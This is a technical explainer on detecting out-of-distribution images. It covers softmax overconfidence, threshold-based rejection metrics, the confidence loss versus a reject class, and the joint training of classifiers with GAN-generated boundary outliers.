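# Adversarially trained outlier generators for rejecting unfamiliar images

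## Rejecting unfamiliar images: scores, thresholds and training outliers

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed list of classes. Its developers train it on labelled examples and then usually test it on new images of the same kind. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) use the term "closed-set assumption" for the assumption that test images come from the same distribution as the training images. This assumption often fails in use. For example, a network that reads road signs for a self-driving car may be given an image of a sign introduced after its training ended, and it will still label it as one of the signs on its list.

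In-distribution data are inputs from the same distribution as a classifier's training images. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or outlier, comes from outside that distribution, and in image classification it is usually an image of none of the known classes. OOD detection is the task of recognising outliers so that the system can reject them instead of labelling them. One family of methods uses outliers during training. Since nobody can collect every kind of image that might turn up, some of these methods train a second network, a generator, to produce artificial outliers. This training is adversarial in the sense that the generator learns in competition with another network.

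### Why classifiers give confident answers to unfamiliar images

Most classifiers end with the softmax function. For an input $x$ and $K$ classes, the network computes $K$ numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, known as logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The classifier's probabilities for the known classes add up to one, which leaves none for "something else". Its answer is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Given a photograph of a shoe, the best a classifier of handwritten digits can do is assign a probability of one tenth to each digit.

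Classifiers rarely spread probability evenly across classes. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes this to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. With ten classes, if one logit is 5 higher than each of the other nine, its class receives 94% of the probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

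Classifiers can also be highly confident about unfamiliar images that have real structure. In *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested an MNIST classifier on digits mixed with 31,460 characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting in 50 alphabets, after removing characters that a person might mistake for digits. The classifier gave 5,644 images a confidence of 1, to the limit of the computer's precision, and 343 of these were Omniglot characters. They explain that training only requires the classifier to separate the known classes from one another, so its confidence tends to grow with distance from the boundary between them, and an input can be far from both that boundary and every training image. They illustrate this with two classes in two dimensions and acknowledge that the argument does not immediately extend to real images.

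Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that, under one condition, scaling up almost any input to a ReLU network drives the probability of one class towards 1. A ReLU network consists of units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, the path eventually stays in a single region, where the logit for class $k$ has the form $\alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$. The logit with the largest slope then exceeds the others by a margin that grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the probability of its class tends to 1. The condition is that no two classes share the same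 slope vector $v_k$ in any region.

The theorem requires input values that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range, so it does not strictly apply to images. An experiment in the same paper suggests that the effect also occurs within that range. The researchers scaled up random noise until ordinary classifiers were 99.9% confident about it, then forced the pixels back into range. Depending on the dataset, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%.

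### Scores, thresholds and regions

Confidence may be a poor guide in absolute terms and still be useful for ranking. A score is a number computed from the classifier's output that ranks inputs from familiar to unfamiliar. The simplest is the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, the largest softmax probability:

$$s(x) = \max_k \, p_k(x)$$

To turn a score into a decision, the user picks a threshold $\delta$. The acceptance region is the set of inputs with $s(x) \ge \delta$, which the system then classifies. The rejection region is everything else.

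The usual way to choose $\delta$ needs no outliers at all. Suppose that a digit classifier has 1,000 held-out digits, images of the familiar kind that played no part in its training. The user sorts their scores from highest to lowest and reads off the 950th, which is, say, 0.62. With $\delta = 0.62$ the system accepts 950 of the held-out digits and rejects 50. On new digits the accepted share will be close to 95%, give or take about 0.7 percentage points for a sample of this size. Now three test images arrive:

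- A clearly written 7 scores 0.99. The system accepts it and labels it 7.
- A photograph of a shirt scores 0.41, and the system rejects it.
- A Greek letter scores 0.97. The system accepts it and calls it a 2.

The user could reject the letter by raising the threshold to 0.98, but this would also reject every genuine digit that scores below 0.98. Raising the threshold cannot reject the 343 Omniglot characters with a confidence of 1, because 1 is the highest possible score.

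### Measuring rejection

The main measure is the outlier rejection rate at 95% acceptance, which is the share of test outliers that the system rejects when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution test images. Many papers report its complement, FPR95, which is the share of outliers that the system accepts at the same threshold.

A second measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of in-distribution images accepted against the share of outliers accepted at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random in-distribution image scores higher than a random outlier. It is 100% for perfect ranking and 50% for random scoring.

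AUROC and the rejection rate at a fixed threshold can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Hein and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, against SVHN, a set of house-number digits. Its AUROC was 85%, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image as more familiar than a randomly chosen SVHN image about 85% of the time. But at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it rejected under 22% of the SVHN images.

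Papers differ in which class they treat as positive, which matters when comparing their results. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) counts in-distribution images as positive and reports the true negative rate (TNR) at a 95% true positive rate (TPR). *SEE-OoD* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2023) counts outliers as positive and reports the TPR at a 95% TNR. Both figures are the share of outliers rejected when 95% of in-distribution images are accepted. *SEE-OoD* also reverses the score, using one minus the largest probability, so a high score marks an unfamiliar image. These differences don't affect AUROC, which stays the same when the labels are swapped and the scores reversed.

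Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the baseline performed well above chance on every pair of image sets they tried. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 92% on notMNIST, a set of printed letters, but the AUROC was still 85% because genuine digits scored even higher. The score is still widely used. In the table of methods that Salehi and colleagues compiled, four of the nine entries for OOD detection rely on the largest softmax probability, one of them after rescaling the logits.

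The score's quality depends heavily on the classifier. Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUROC of 97% for a CIFAR-10 classifier against Gaussian noise. Lee and colleagues report 10% with the same score, the same classes and similar noise, meaning that the noise nearly always scored higher than the photographs. But the networks differed, with the earlier one misclassifying about 5% of its ordinary test images and the later one about 20%. Lee and colleagues conclude that improving the score is not enough and that the classifier must be trained differently. Hein and colleagues reach a similar view from their theorem, because a method that only processes the classifier's output cannot pick out inputs for which that output looks the same as a confident correct answer.

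### What makes one region tighter than another

Changing a detector's training changes the shape of its acceptance region, and the aim is to make that region fit the in-distribution data closely. If two regions accept the same share of in-distribution data, the tighter one accepts less of everything else. Comparisons should hold that share equal because raising the threshold shrinks any acceptance region, and a high enough threshold rejects every outlier simply by rejecting every image.

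"Less of everything else" has two meanings. The first is that the region takes in a smaller volume of the remaining input space. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of points inside a large square. They trained one classifier to be unsure about 100 outliers scattered over the whole square, and it stayed confident on areas well outside the two classes. A second classifier, trained with 100 outliers from a smaller square around the data, was confident only where the labelled points lay. The pictures show levels of confidence rather than regions at a fixed acceptance rate.

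In the other sense, a region is tighter if it accepts fewer test outliers of some stated kind. This sense is the practical one for images, since nobody can draw a region in a space with thousands of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and almost any random choice of them looks like static. A region can therefore lose most of its volume by excluding static, without changing how it handles the photographs a user is likely to encounter.

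Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about smoothed noise and scrambled training pictures. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, its rejection rate rose from 18% to 100% for such noise and from 22% to 85% for house numbers. For CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10 but show other classes, the rate went from 28.5% to 28.0%. Whether training tightened the region of accepted images thus depends on which outliers one counts, and a claim of tightness for real images means little unless those outliers are specified. Song and colleagues also rely on test outliers when they describe the boundary that their method learns as "tighter". Their evidence is that the method's lead over rival methods on these outliers grew as they raised the acceptance rate from 95% to 99%.

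### Where training outliers come from

Training outliers can be noise, real images from other collections, or the output of a trained generator. Noise is easy to produce and requires no guess about what the classifier will meet, but, as the CIFAR-100 result suggests, it may do nothing for outliers that resemble the data. Outlier exposure trains the classifier against a fixed set of real images from other collections. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar text, describes such a set as a stand-in, because outliers that fully represent those met in use are hard to find. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023) adds that the gaps are worst close to the in-distribution data, where collecting examples in advance may be infeasible. A trained generator can in principle supply outliers there and move them as the classifier improves.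 Whatever the source, the classifier learns either to spread its probability for outliers evenly over the known classes, through a penalty in what Lee and colleagues call the confidence loss, or to put outliers into an extra "reject" class.

### Generative adversarial networks

The generators in question descend from the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed as a way to produce realistic data. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. With $P_{\text{in}}$ for the distribution of the training images, the two networks play a game over one quantity:

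$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{in}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator's updates raise this quantity by moving $D$ towards 1 on real images and towards 0 on generated ones. The generator's updates lower it by changing the generated images so that $D$ moves towards 1 on them.

It is possible to work out where the game would end if both players could be any function at all. Write $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_G(x)$ for the densities of real and generated images. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator at each point is

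$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_G(x)}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives a constant plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much they differ and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore minimizes the objective by reproducing the data distribution exactly, at which point $D$ equals one half everywhere and does no better than chance.

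Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that the game converges to this point if each player can adjust its function directly. In practice, the players are neural networks that adjust their weights instead. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the objective then lacks the convexity that standard convergence results require, and that the usual practice of alternating gradient steps between the networks is not guaranteed to converge.

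The ideal end point of adversarial training is a problem for rejecting outliers, because a generator that copies the data perfectly supplies none. If the classifier had to be unsure about the generator's images, it would have to be both confident and unsure about the same images. With ten classes and equal weight on the two requirements, the best compromise on an unambiguous image is a probability of 0.55 for the right class. This compromise lowers the scores of familiar images and provides no information about unfamiliar ones.

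*Good Semi-supervised Learning that Requires a Bad GAN* (2017) proves a related result for semi-supervised learning, where a few labelled images accompany many unlabelled ones and the goal is accuracy on the known classes, not rejection. Suppose the generator matches the data exactly and the discriminator, which is also the classifier, has unlimited capacity. Then for every optimal solution of ordinary supervised training, the objective with an extra class for generated images has an optimal solution with the same generalisation error, so adding the class does not rule out solutions that generalise badly.

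Real GANs don't reproduce their training data distribution perfectly, and Lee and colleagues suggest that a few GAN samples may fall in the low-density region at the edge of the data, where outliers would be useful. But an ordinary GAN produces such samples only when it falls short of its training objective, so a generator for outliers needs a loss that rewards images close to the in-distribution data but outside it.

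## What the classifier learns from outliers, and the region that results

Before designing a generator, it helps to know what a classifier learns from outliers. What it learns is easiest to work out if the source of outliers stays fixed while the classifier trains. As before, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is the density of in-distribution images. The density of the training outliers is $p_G(x)$, whether they come from a generator, a noise formula or a collection of photographs.

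### The confidence loss and the reject class

The confidence loss leaves the classifier with its $K$ known classes and penalises confident predictions on outliers. Lee and colleagues define it as

$$L_{\text{conf}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, p(x))\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, which falls as the classifier gives more probability to the correct class $y$. In the second term, $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution, which gives each class a probability of $1/K$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the classifier's prediction is from uniform:

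$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, p(x)) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K} \log \frac{1/K}{p_k(x)}$$

The divergence is zero for a uniform prediction and grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. With ten classes, a prediction of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others has a divergence of 1.85. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Lee and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and chose the best for each set of test outliers, using 1,000 images from that set. Song and colleagues use a Wasserstein score instead of the divergence.

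The alternative is to add a reject class, which is output number $K+1$, and to treat outliers as labelled examples of it:

$$L_{\text{rej}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}\left[-\log p_{K+1}(x)\right]$$

The most direct score is then $1 - p_{K+1}(x)$, the total probability of the known classes.

Some early methods trained a reject class on synthetic images. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (Ge, Demyanov and colleagues, 2017) proposed G-OpenMax, which uses a GAN to synthesise images that stand for unknown classes. *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (Neal, Olson and colleagues, 2018) used a GAN to search for images close to a training image but belonging to none of the known classes. In both methods, the synthetic images stay the same while the final classifier trains on them.

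Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-Distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, used real images as outliers. They trained a digit classifier with a "dustbin" class of 10,000 printed letters from notMNIST. The network put 99.96% of the remaining letters in the dustbin. It also put 65% of a set of adversarial digits there (digits altered slightly to cause mistakes), although it had not trained on any. A CIFAR-10 classifier with a dustbin class of CIFAR-100 pictures rejected 95% of held-out CIFAR-100 pictures but only 30% of adversarial images. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 90.5% to 88.6%.

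### The ideal solution compares two densities

Suppose that a classifier can make any prediction at any input, regardless of its predictions elsewhere, and that it has unlimited training data. Minimising the confidence loss then means minimising the contribution of each point separately. Let $P(k \mid x)$ be the true probability that a familiar image $x$ belongs to class $k$. Apart from a constant, the contribution of $x$ is

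$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ p_{\text{in}}(x) P(k \mid x) + \frac{\beta \, p_G(x)}{K} \right] \log p_k(x)$$

The brackets contain a fixed weight for each class. A sum of this form is smallest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights, and the weights add up to $p_{\text{in}}(x) + \beta p_G(x)$. The ideal prediction is therefore

$$p_k^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x) P(k \mid x) + \beta \, p_G(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \beta \, p_G(x)}$$

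This is a weighted average of the true class probabilities and a uniform prediction. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove the same result in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

The formula becomes simpler if the classes are separable, meaning that every familiar image clearly belongs to one class. One of the $P(k \mid x)$ is then 1 and the rest are 0. Rearranging shows that the largest probability reaches a threshold $\delta$ exactly when

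$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_G(x)} \ge \frac{\beta(\delta - 1/K)}{1 - \delta}$$

With ten classes, $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the right-hand side is $0.8/0.1 = 8$. The system accepts an image only where familiar images are at least eight times as dense as training outliers. With $\delta = 0.99$, the ratio must be at least 89.

The same reasoning applies to the reject class. Its ideal probability is $\beta p_G(x)$ divided by $p_{\text{in}}(x) + \beta p_G(x)$, so the score is

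$$1 - p_{K+1}^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \beta \, p_G(x)}$$

This score also depends only on the ratio of the two densities. For ten separable classes and $\beta = 1$, the two ideal scores are:

| $p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_G(x)$ | Largest probability, confidence loss | One minus the reject probability |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1/8 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
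| 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The two losses give images different scores but rank them in the same order, so a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images produces the same region with either loss. In this ideal case, the value of $\beta$ doesn't change the region either. Doubling $\beta$ doubles the ratio needed to reach a given score, but it also lowers the scores of familiar images, so the 95% threshold falls with them.

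Bitterwolf and colleagues show that energy-based detection, which looks quite different, also depends on the ratio. This method computes a single number, the energy, from all the logits and trains the network to give familiar images a low energy and outliers a high one. The ideal energy ranks images in the same order as the reject class does.

### How outliers shape the region

The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that among all regions that accept 95% of familiar images, the one with the highest values of $p_{\text{in}}/p_G$ accepts the fewest outliers drawn from $p_G$. The ideal classifier thresholds this ratio, so it rejects as many outliers of the kind it trained on as possible. How well it rejects other kinds depends on where the training outliers were.

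A one-dimensional example shows how much the placement of outliers can affect the acceptance region. Let familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and let training outliers follow an identical curve around 3. The ratio of familiar density to outlier density is $e^{4.5 - 3x}$, which falls steadily as $x$ increases. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs therefore accepts everything below 1.64, including $-10$ and $-1{,}000$. If half of the outliers move to an identical curve around $-3$, the region that accepts 95% of familiar inputs becomes the interval from $-1.96$ to $1.96$, which excludes $-10$ and $-1{,}000$.

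Training against uniform noise over a wide range produces the same interval. When $p_G$ is constant, the ratio is proportional to $p_{\text{in}}$, so the classifier accepts the region where familiar inputs are densest. In theory, this region has the smallest volume of any that contains the same share of familiar inputs.

Training a network to reject uniform noise works badly for rejecting unfamiliar real images. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from uniform noise and tested it on other sets. Its AUROC was 100% against uniform noise, 71% against house numbers and 47% against CIFAR-100. The average over seven sets other than uniform noise was 46%, slightly worse than random scoring. The training task was so easy that the loss came close to zero within the first few passes through the data. They explain that uniform noise almost never resembles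 a real image, so training on it does not control how the network scores real images that differ from CIFAR-10.

Better estimates of density would not necessarily solve the problem. The same paper tested PixelCNN++, a model that estimates the density of images directly. It had an AUROC of 7% against house numbers, so it nearly always gave them a higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs.

### When classes overlap

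The two losses no longer produce the same ranking if some familiar images are ambiguous. Let $d(x)$ stand for the ideal reject-class score, $p_{\text{in}}(x)/(p_{\text{in}}(x) + \beta p_G(x))$. With the confidence loss, the largest ideal probability is

$$\max_k \, p_k^*(x) = \frac{1}{K} + d(x)\left[\max_k P(k \mid x) - \frac{1}{K}\right]$$

An image can thus receive a low score because it resembles the outliers or because its class is unclear.

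Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary classifier that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country. One side of the coin is the same in every country, and half of the training photographs show that side. The training outliers are photographs of poker chips. For a photograph of the common side, the ideal classifier gives each country a probability of $1/K$, because the image doesn't show which country issued the coin. The confidence loss trains it to make the same prediction for a poker chip. Since half of the coin photographs get this score, which is the lowest possible, a threshold that accepts 95% of all coin photographs also accepts every poker chip. A reject class avoids the problem because its probability can be close to 0 for coins and close to 1 for chips.

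A classifier with a reject class can score an image by $d(x)$, which is one minus the reject probability, or by the largest probability among the known classes, $d(x) \max_k P(k \mid x)$. The second score is high only if the image looks familiar and clearly belongs to one class. If test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, $d(x)$ is the best score. Otherwise, the class probabilities may provide useful information that the training outliers did not.

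Bitterwolf and colleagues tested how much this matters by training CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same architecture and training schedule, using OpenImages, a collection of nearly 9 million photographs, as outliers. The table gives the outlier rejection rate at 95% acceptance. The average covers seven sets of test outliers that the classifiers did not see in training.

| Training | Score | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 | Average |
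|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | Largest probability | 52.1% | 39.6% | 47.0% |
| Confidence loss | Largest probability | 90.4% | 46.0% | 84.8% |
| Reject class | One minus the reject probability | 97.6% | 28.0% | 81.2% |
| Reject class | Largest probability of a known class | 92.5% | 44.8% | 83.5% |

Outlier training nearly doubled the average rejection rate with either loss, and the choice of loss made much less difference. But the choice of score mattered for particular outliers. One minus the reject probability was the best score for house numbers and the worst for CIFAR-100, where it rejected fewer images than a classifier trained without outliers. This may be because OpenImages contains many photographs like those in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the density ratio does little to separate these two sets. The ordinary classifier can still be less certain about the class of a CIFAR-100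 image than that of a CIFAR-10 image.

Averaged over five combinations of familiar images and training outliers, the confidence loss and both reject-class scores had rejection rates between 80% and 81%. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best. For an unknown situation, they recommend using the largest probability of a known class as the score, computed by either a classifier with a reject class or one that shares its layers with a separate outlier detector.

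A network that only distinguished CIFAR-10 from OpenImages rejected 76.5% of test outliers on average. When it shared its layers with a classifier of the ten known classes, the rate rose to 80.4%, and using the predictions of both raised it to 84%. The formula for the ideal solution does not account for the benefit of sharing layers, because it assumes a classifier with no limits on what it can learn.

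### Far from all the training data

The ideal solution also doesn't determine what a trained network predicts where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_G$ are both practically zero. Training provides no examples there, so the loss doesn't constrain the prediction, and the network extrapolates from what it learned elsewhere. In the one-dimensional example with outliers on both sides, the formula would reject an input of $-50$, but a real network could predict anything there because in practice no training sample would come near $-50$.

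Lee and colleagues hope that a classifier trained to be unsure about generated outliers close to the data will also be unsure further out. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that this is unlikely in a ReLU network. They build on Hein and colleagues' theorem that such a network's confidence tends to 1 along almost any line away from the origin.

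The logit with the steepest slope eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin, so confidence stays below 1 only if at least two classes tie for the steepest slope. A fully uniform prediction requires all $K$ classes to tie. The confidence loss can make the logits equal at the training outliers, but this does not force their slopes to be equal further out. A slight change in the weights would also break an exact tie.

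With a reject class, the logits do not need to tie far from the data. The network can be arbitrarily confident there, provided that it is confident in the reject class. This happens if the reject logit has the steepest slope in every region that extends to infinity, and a small change in the weights would not undo it. Vernekar and colleagues expect training to lead to such a solution if the outliers surround the familiar data well, but acknowledge that they cannot guarantee it.

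Their case for images is weaker because, as they concede, the theorem does not directly cover bounded pixel values. But high confidence only requires one logit to be sufficiently larger than the others, and they consider this likely somewhere within the valid pixel range if all training outliers lie close to the data.

Results from Hein and colleagues support the concern, although their outliers were noise rather than images from the edge of the data. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about smoothed noise, and its average confidence on new noise of this kind was 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. They then searched near each noise image for the one that gave the highest confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. The resulting images had valid pixel values and still looked like noise, but the classifier's average confidence on them was 98.5%.

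Training on the results of this search fixed most of the problem. A second classifier, trained to give low confidence on the picture near each noise image that had drawn the highest confidence, had an average confidence of 11% in the same test. In the experiment with scaled-up noise, the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8 to 45. Only 3.4% of the images still had a confidence above 95% once returned to the valid range, compared with 99.9% for an ordinary classifier. For a classifier of house numbers, however, the share was 50%. Outlier training can thus move high-confidence regions further away, and out of much of the valid range, without removing them.

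The problem depends on the type of network. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network's predictions become uniform far from the training data. Its logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points, and these bumps fade with distance, so all the logits approach zero. Hein and colleagues knew of no similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks and called finding one an important open problem.

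### Comparing the two losses with boundary outliers

Vernekar and colleagues tested their argument on points in a plane. The familiar data consisted of two classes, each a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1, centred at $(-10, 0)$ and $(10, 0)$. Any point more than three standard deviations from both centres counted as an outlier. The network had two hidden layers of 500 ReLU units, like the one Lee and colleagues used for a similar experiment. The test outliers covered a square from $-50$ to 50 in each direction. The two clouds take up less than 1% of this square.

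In one version of the experiment, the training outliers lay close to the two clouds. A classifier trained with the confidence loss was highly confident about many test outliers far from the data, so no threshold on its confidence could separate them from familiar points. A classifier with a reject class put the test outliers in that class. The results were similar with other numbers of hidden units and input dimensions. With sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, fewer distant outliers received high confidence.

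When the training outliers came from the whole square instead, both losses worked well. This fits the explanation, since each loss then constrained the classifier everywhere in the test area. A few hundred points can cover a square reasonably well, but no feasible number can cover the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images.

The first result seems to conflict with that of Lee and colleagues, whose classifier stayed unsure far from the data after training on outliers from a smaller square. The results possibly differ because the outliers used by Lee and colleagues were scattered over an area 40 units wide, while those of Vernekar and colleagues lay close to the clouds. Both papers present pictures instead of rejection rates, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

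On real images, Lee and colleagues found the reject class worse than the confidence loss. They trained a classifier with each loss, using house numbers as the outliers. The text of their appendix names SVHN as the familiar set, but the figures match those that the paper reports elsewhere for CIFAR-10. Both classifiers rejected over 99% of new house numbers. For outliers of other kinds, the rejection rates at 95% acceptance were:

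| Test outliers | No outliers in training | Confidence loss | Reject class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (photographs of objects) | 13.6% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 14.0% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 2.8% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the failure of the reject class to overfitting to the training outliers. Vernekar and colleagues suggest instead that the generated outliers may not have followed the boundary of the data well. But the outliers in this experiment were real images of house numbers, not generated ones. Their explanation may still hold for outliers in general, because house numbers surround the CIFAR-10 data no better than generated images that miss most of its boundary.

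The result resembles the one-dimensional example with outliers on one side only. A network can learn to tell CIFAR-10 from house numbers by detecting features of house numbers, which photographs of other objects lack. The AUROC of the reject class against TinyImageNet was 5%, so the network nearly always scored these photographs as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images. Training with the confidence loss also did badly, and rejected fewer images from both sets of photographs than ordinary training did.

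The comparison is not entirely fair to the reject class, because the score changed along with the loss. Lee and colleagues used one minus the reject probability as the score, which depends heavily on the choice of training outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained on house numbers and found that including the class probabilities in the score helped. Using the largest probability of a known class as the score might therefore have improved the reject class's result here too.

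In later work, the reject class performed better on images. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, produced outliers for MNIST with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them. They assumed that digits lie near a thin surface in the space of all images, and used the autoencoder to approximate that surface. Some outliers were training images moved off the surface at right angles. Others lay on the surface, at the edge of the area occupied by the digits. They trained a classifier with a reject class on both kinds.

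The classifier with a reject class rejected 98.4% of handwritten letters while accepting 95% of digits, compared with 69.0% for the method of Lee and colleagues, which combines the confidence loss with outliers from a GAN. For the printed letters of notMNIST, the rates were 100% and 73.5%. Another test used random points as far from the origin as the most distant training image, with pixel values that could fall outside the valid range. The classifier with a reject class rejected all of them, and the one trained with the confidence loss rejected 78.4%. Accuracy on ordinary digits barely changed, from 99.0% to 98.9%. The two methods used different outliers as well as different losses, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement came from the reject class. Vernekar and colleagues credit much of it to their outliers, which they consider more diverse than the GAN's and better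 at covering the boundary.

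## Training a classifier and a boundary-seeking generator together

Outliers used for training work best when they surround the in-distribution data, but a fixed collection rarely does. Lee and colleagues therefore train a generator alongside the classifier, using a loss that should place the generated images just outside the data. The generator needs a discriminator to learn what the data look like, so the method trains three networks at once. Many later papers on generated outliers compare their methods with this one.

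### The joint objective

With $\theta$ for the classifier's weights, the full objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}[-\log p_y(x)] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{in}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

The first two terms are the confidence loss, with the generator as the source of outliers, and the last two are the ordinary GAN objective. The KL term is therefore part of both the classifier's loss and the generator's. No term contains both the classifier and the discriminator, so they affect each other only through the generator's images.

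Lee and colleagues update the three networks in turn. Each update draws a new batch of 64 or 128 samples:

1. The discriminator receives training images, without their labels, and an equal number of generated images. A gradient step raises the average of $\log D(x) + \log(1 - D(G(z)))$. The classifier plays no part.
2. The generator turns new noise into images and passes them through the discriminator and the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. A gradient step lowers the average of $\log(1 - D(G(z))) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(G(z)))$. No real images enter this step, so the generator learns about the data only through the other two networks.
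3. The classifier receives labelled training images and an equal number of newly generated images. A gradient step lowers the average of $-\log p_y(x) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(G(z)))$. The discriminator plays no part.

The cycle then repeats. Lee and colleagues state that it is guaranteed to converge because every update lowers the objective. However, the discriminator's update raises it. After training, the user keeps only the classifier, so scoring a new image takes no more computation than with an ordinary classifier.

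### Two forces on the generator

The GAN term falls when the discriminator gives generated images a higher probability of being real, so minimizing this term moves the images towards the training data. The KL term falls as the classifier's predictions for these images get closer to uniform, so minimizing it moves them to regions where the classifier has low confidence.

A made-up example shows how the two forces combine. Suppose that the generator for a digit classifier could produce any of three images, and that the discriminator and classifier respond as follows:

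| Generated image | $D$ | Classifier's prediction | $\log(1-D)$ | KL | Loss, $\beta = 1$ | Loss, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 7 | 0.50 | 91% for one class, 1% for each other | −0.69 | 1.85 | 1.16 | −0.51 |
| Malformed digit | 0.40 | 37% for one class, 7% for each other | −0.51 | 0.19 | −0.32 | −0.49 |
| Static | 0.01 | 10% for each class | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

With $\beta = 1$, the malformed digit has the lowest loss because it looks somewhat real to the discriminator and the classifier's prediction for it is fairly uncertain. With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL term has so little weight that the clear 7 has a slightly lower loss, and the generator behaves like an ordinary GAN's. Here $\beta$ affects the region at 95% acceptance because it helps determine where the outliers are, whereas it had no effect on that region with an ideal classifier and a fixed source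 of outliers.

The KL term stays well above zero for an image between two classes. If a digit looks equally like a 4 and a 9, and the classifier gives those two classes 46% each and the other eight 1% each, the divergence is 1.54. It comes close to zero only for images that resemble no digit in particular.

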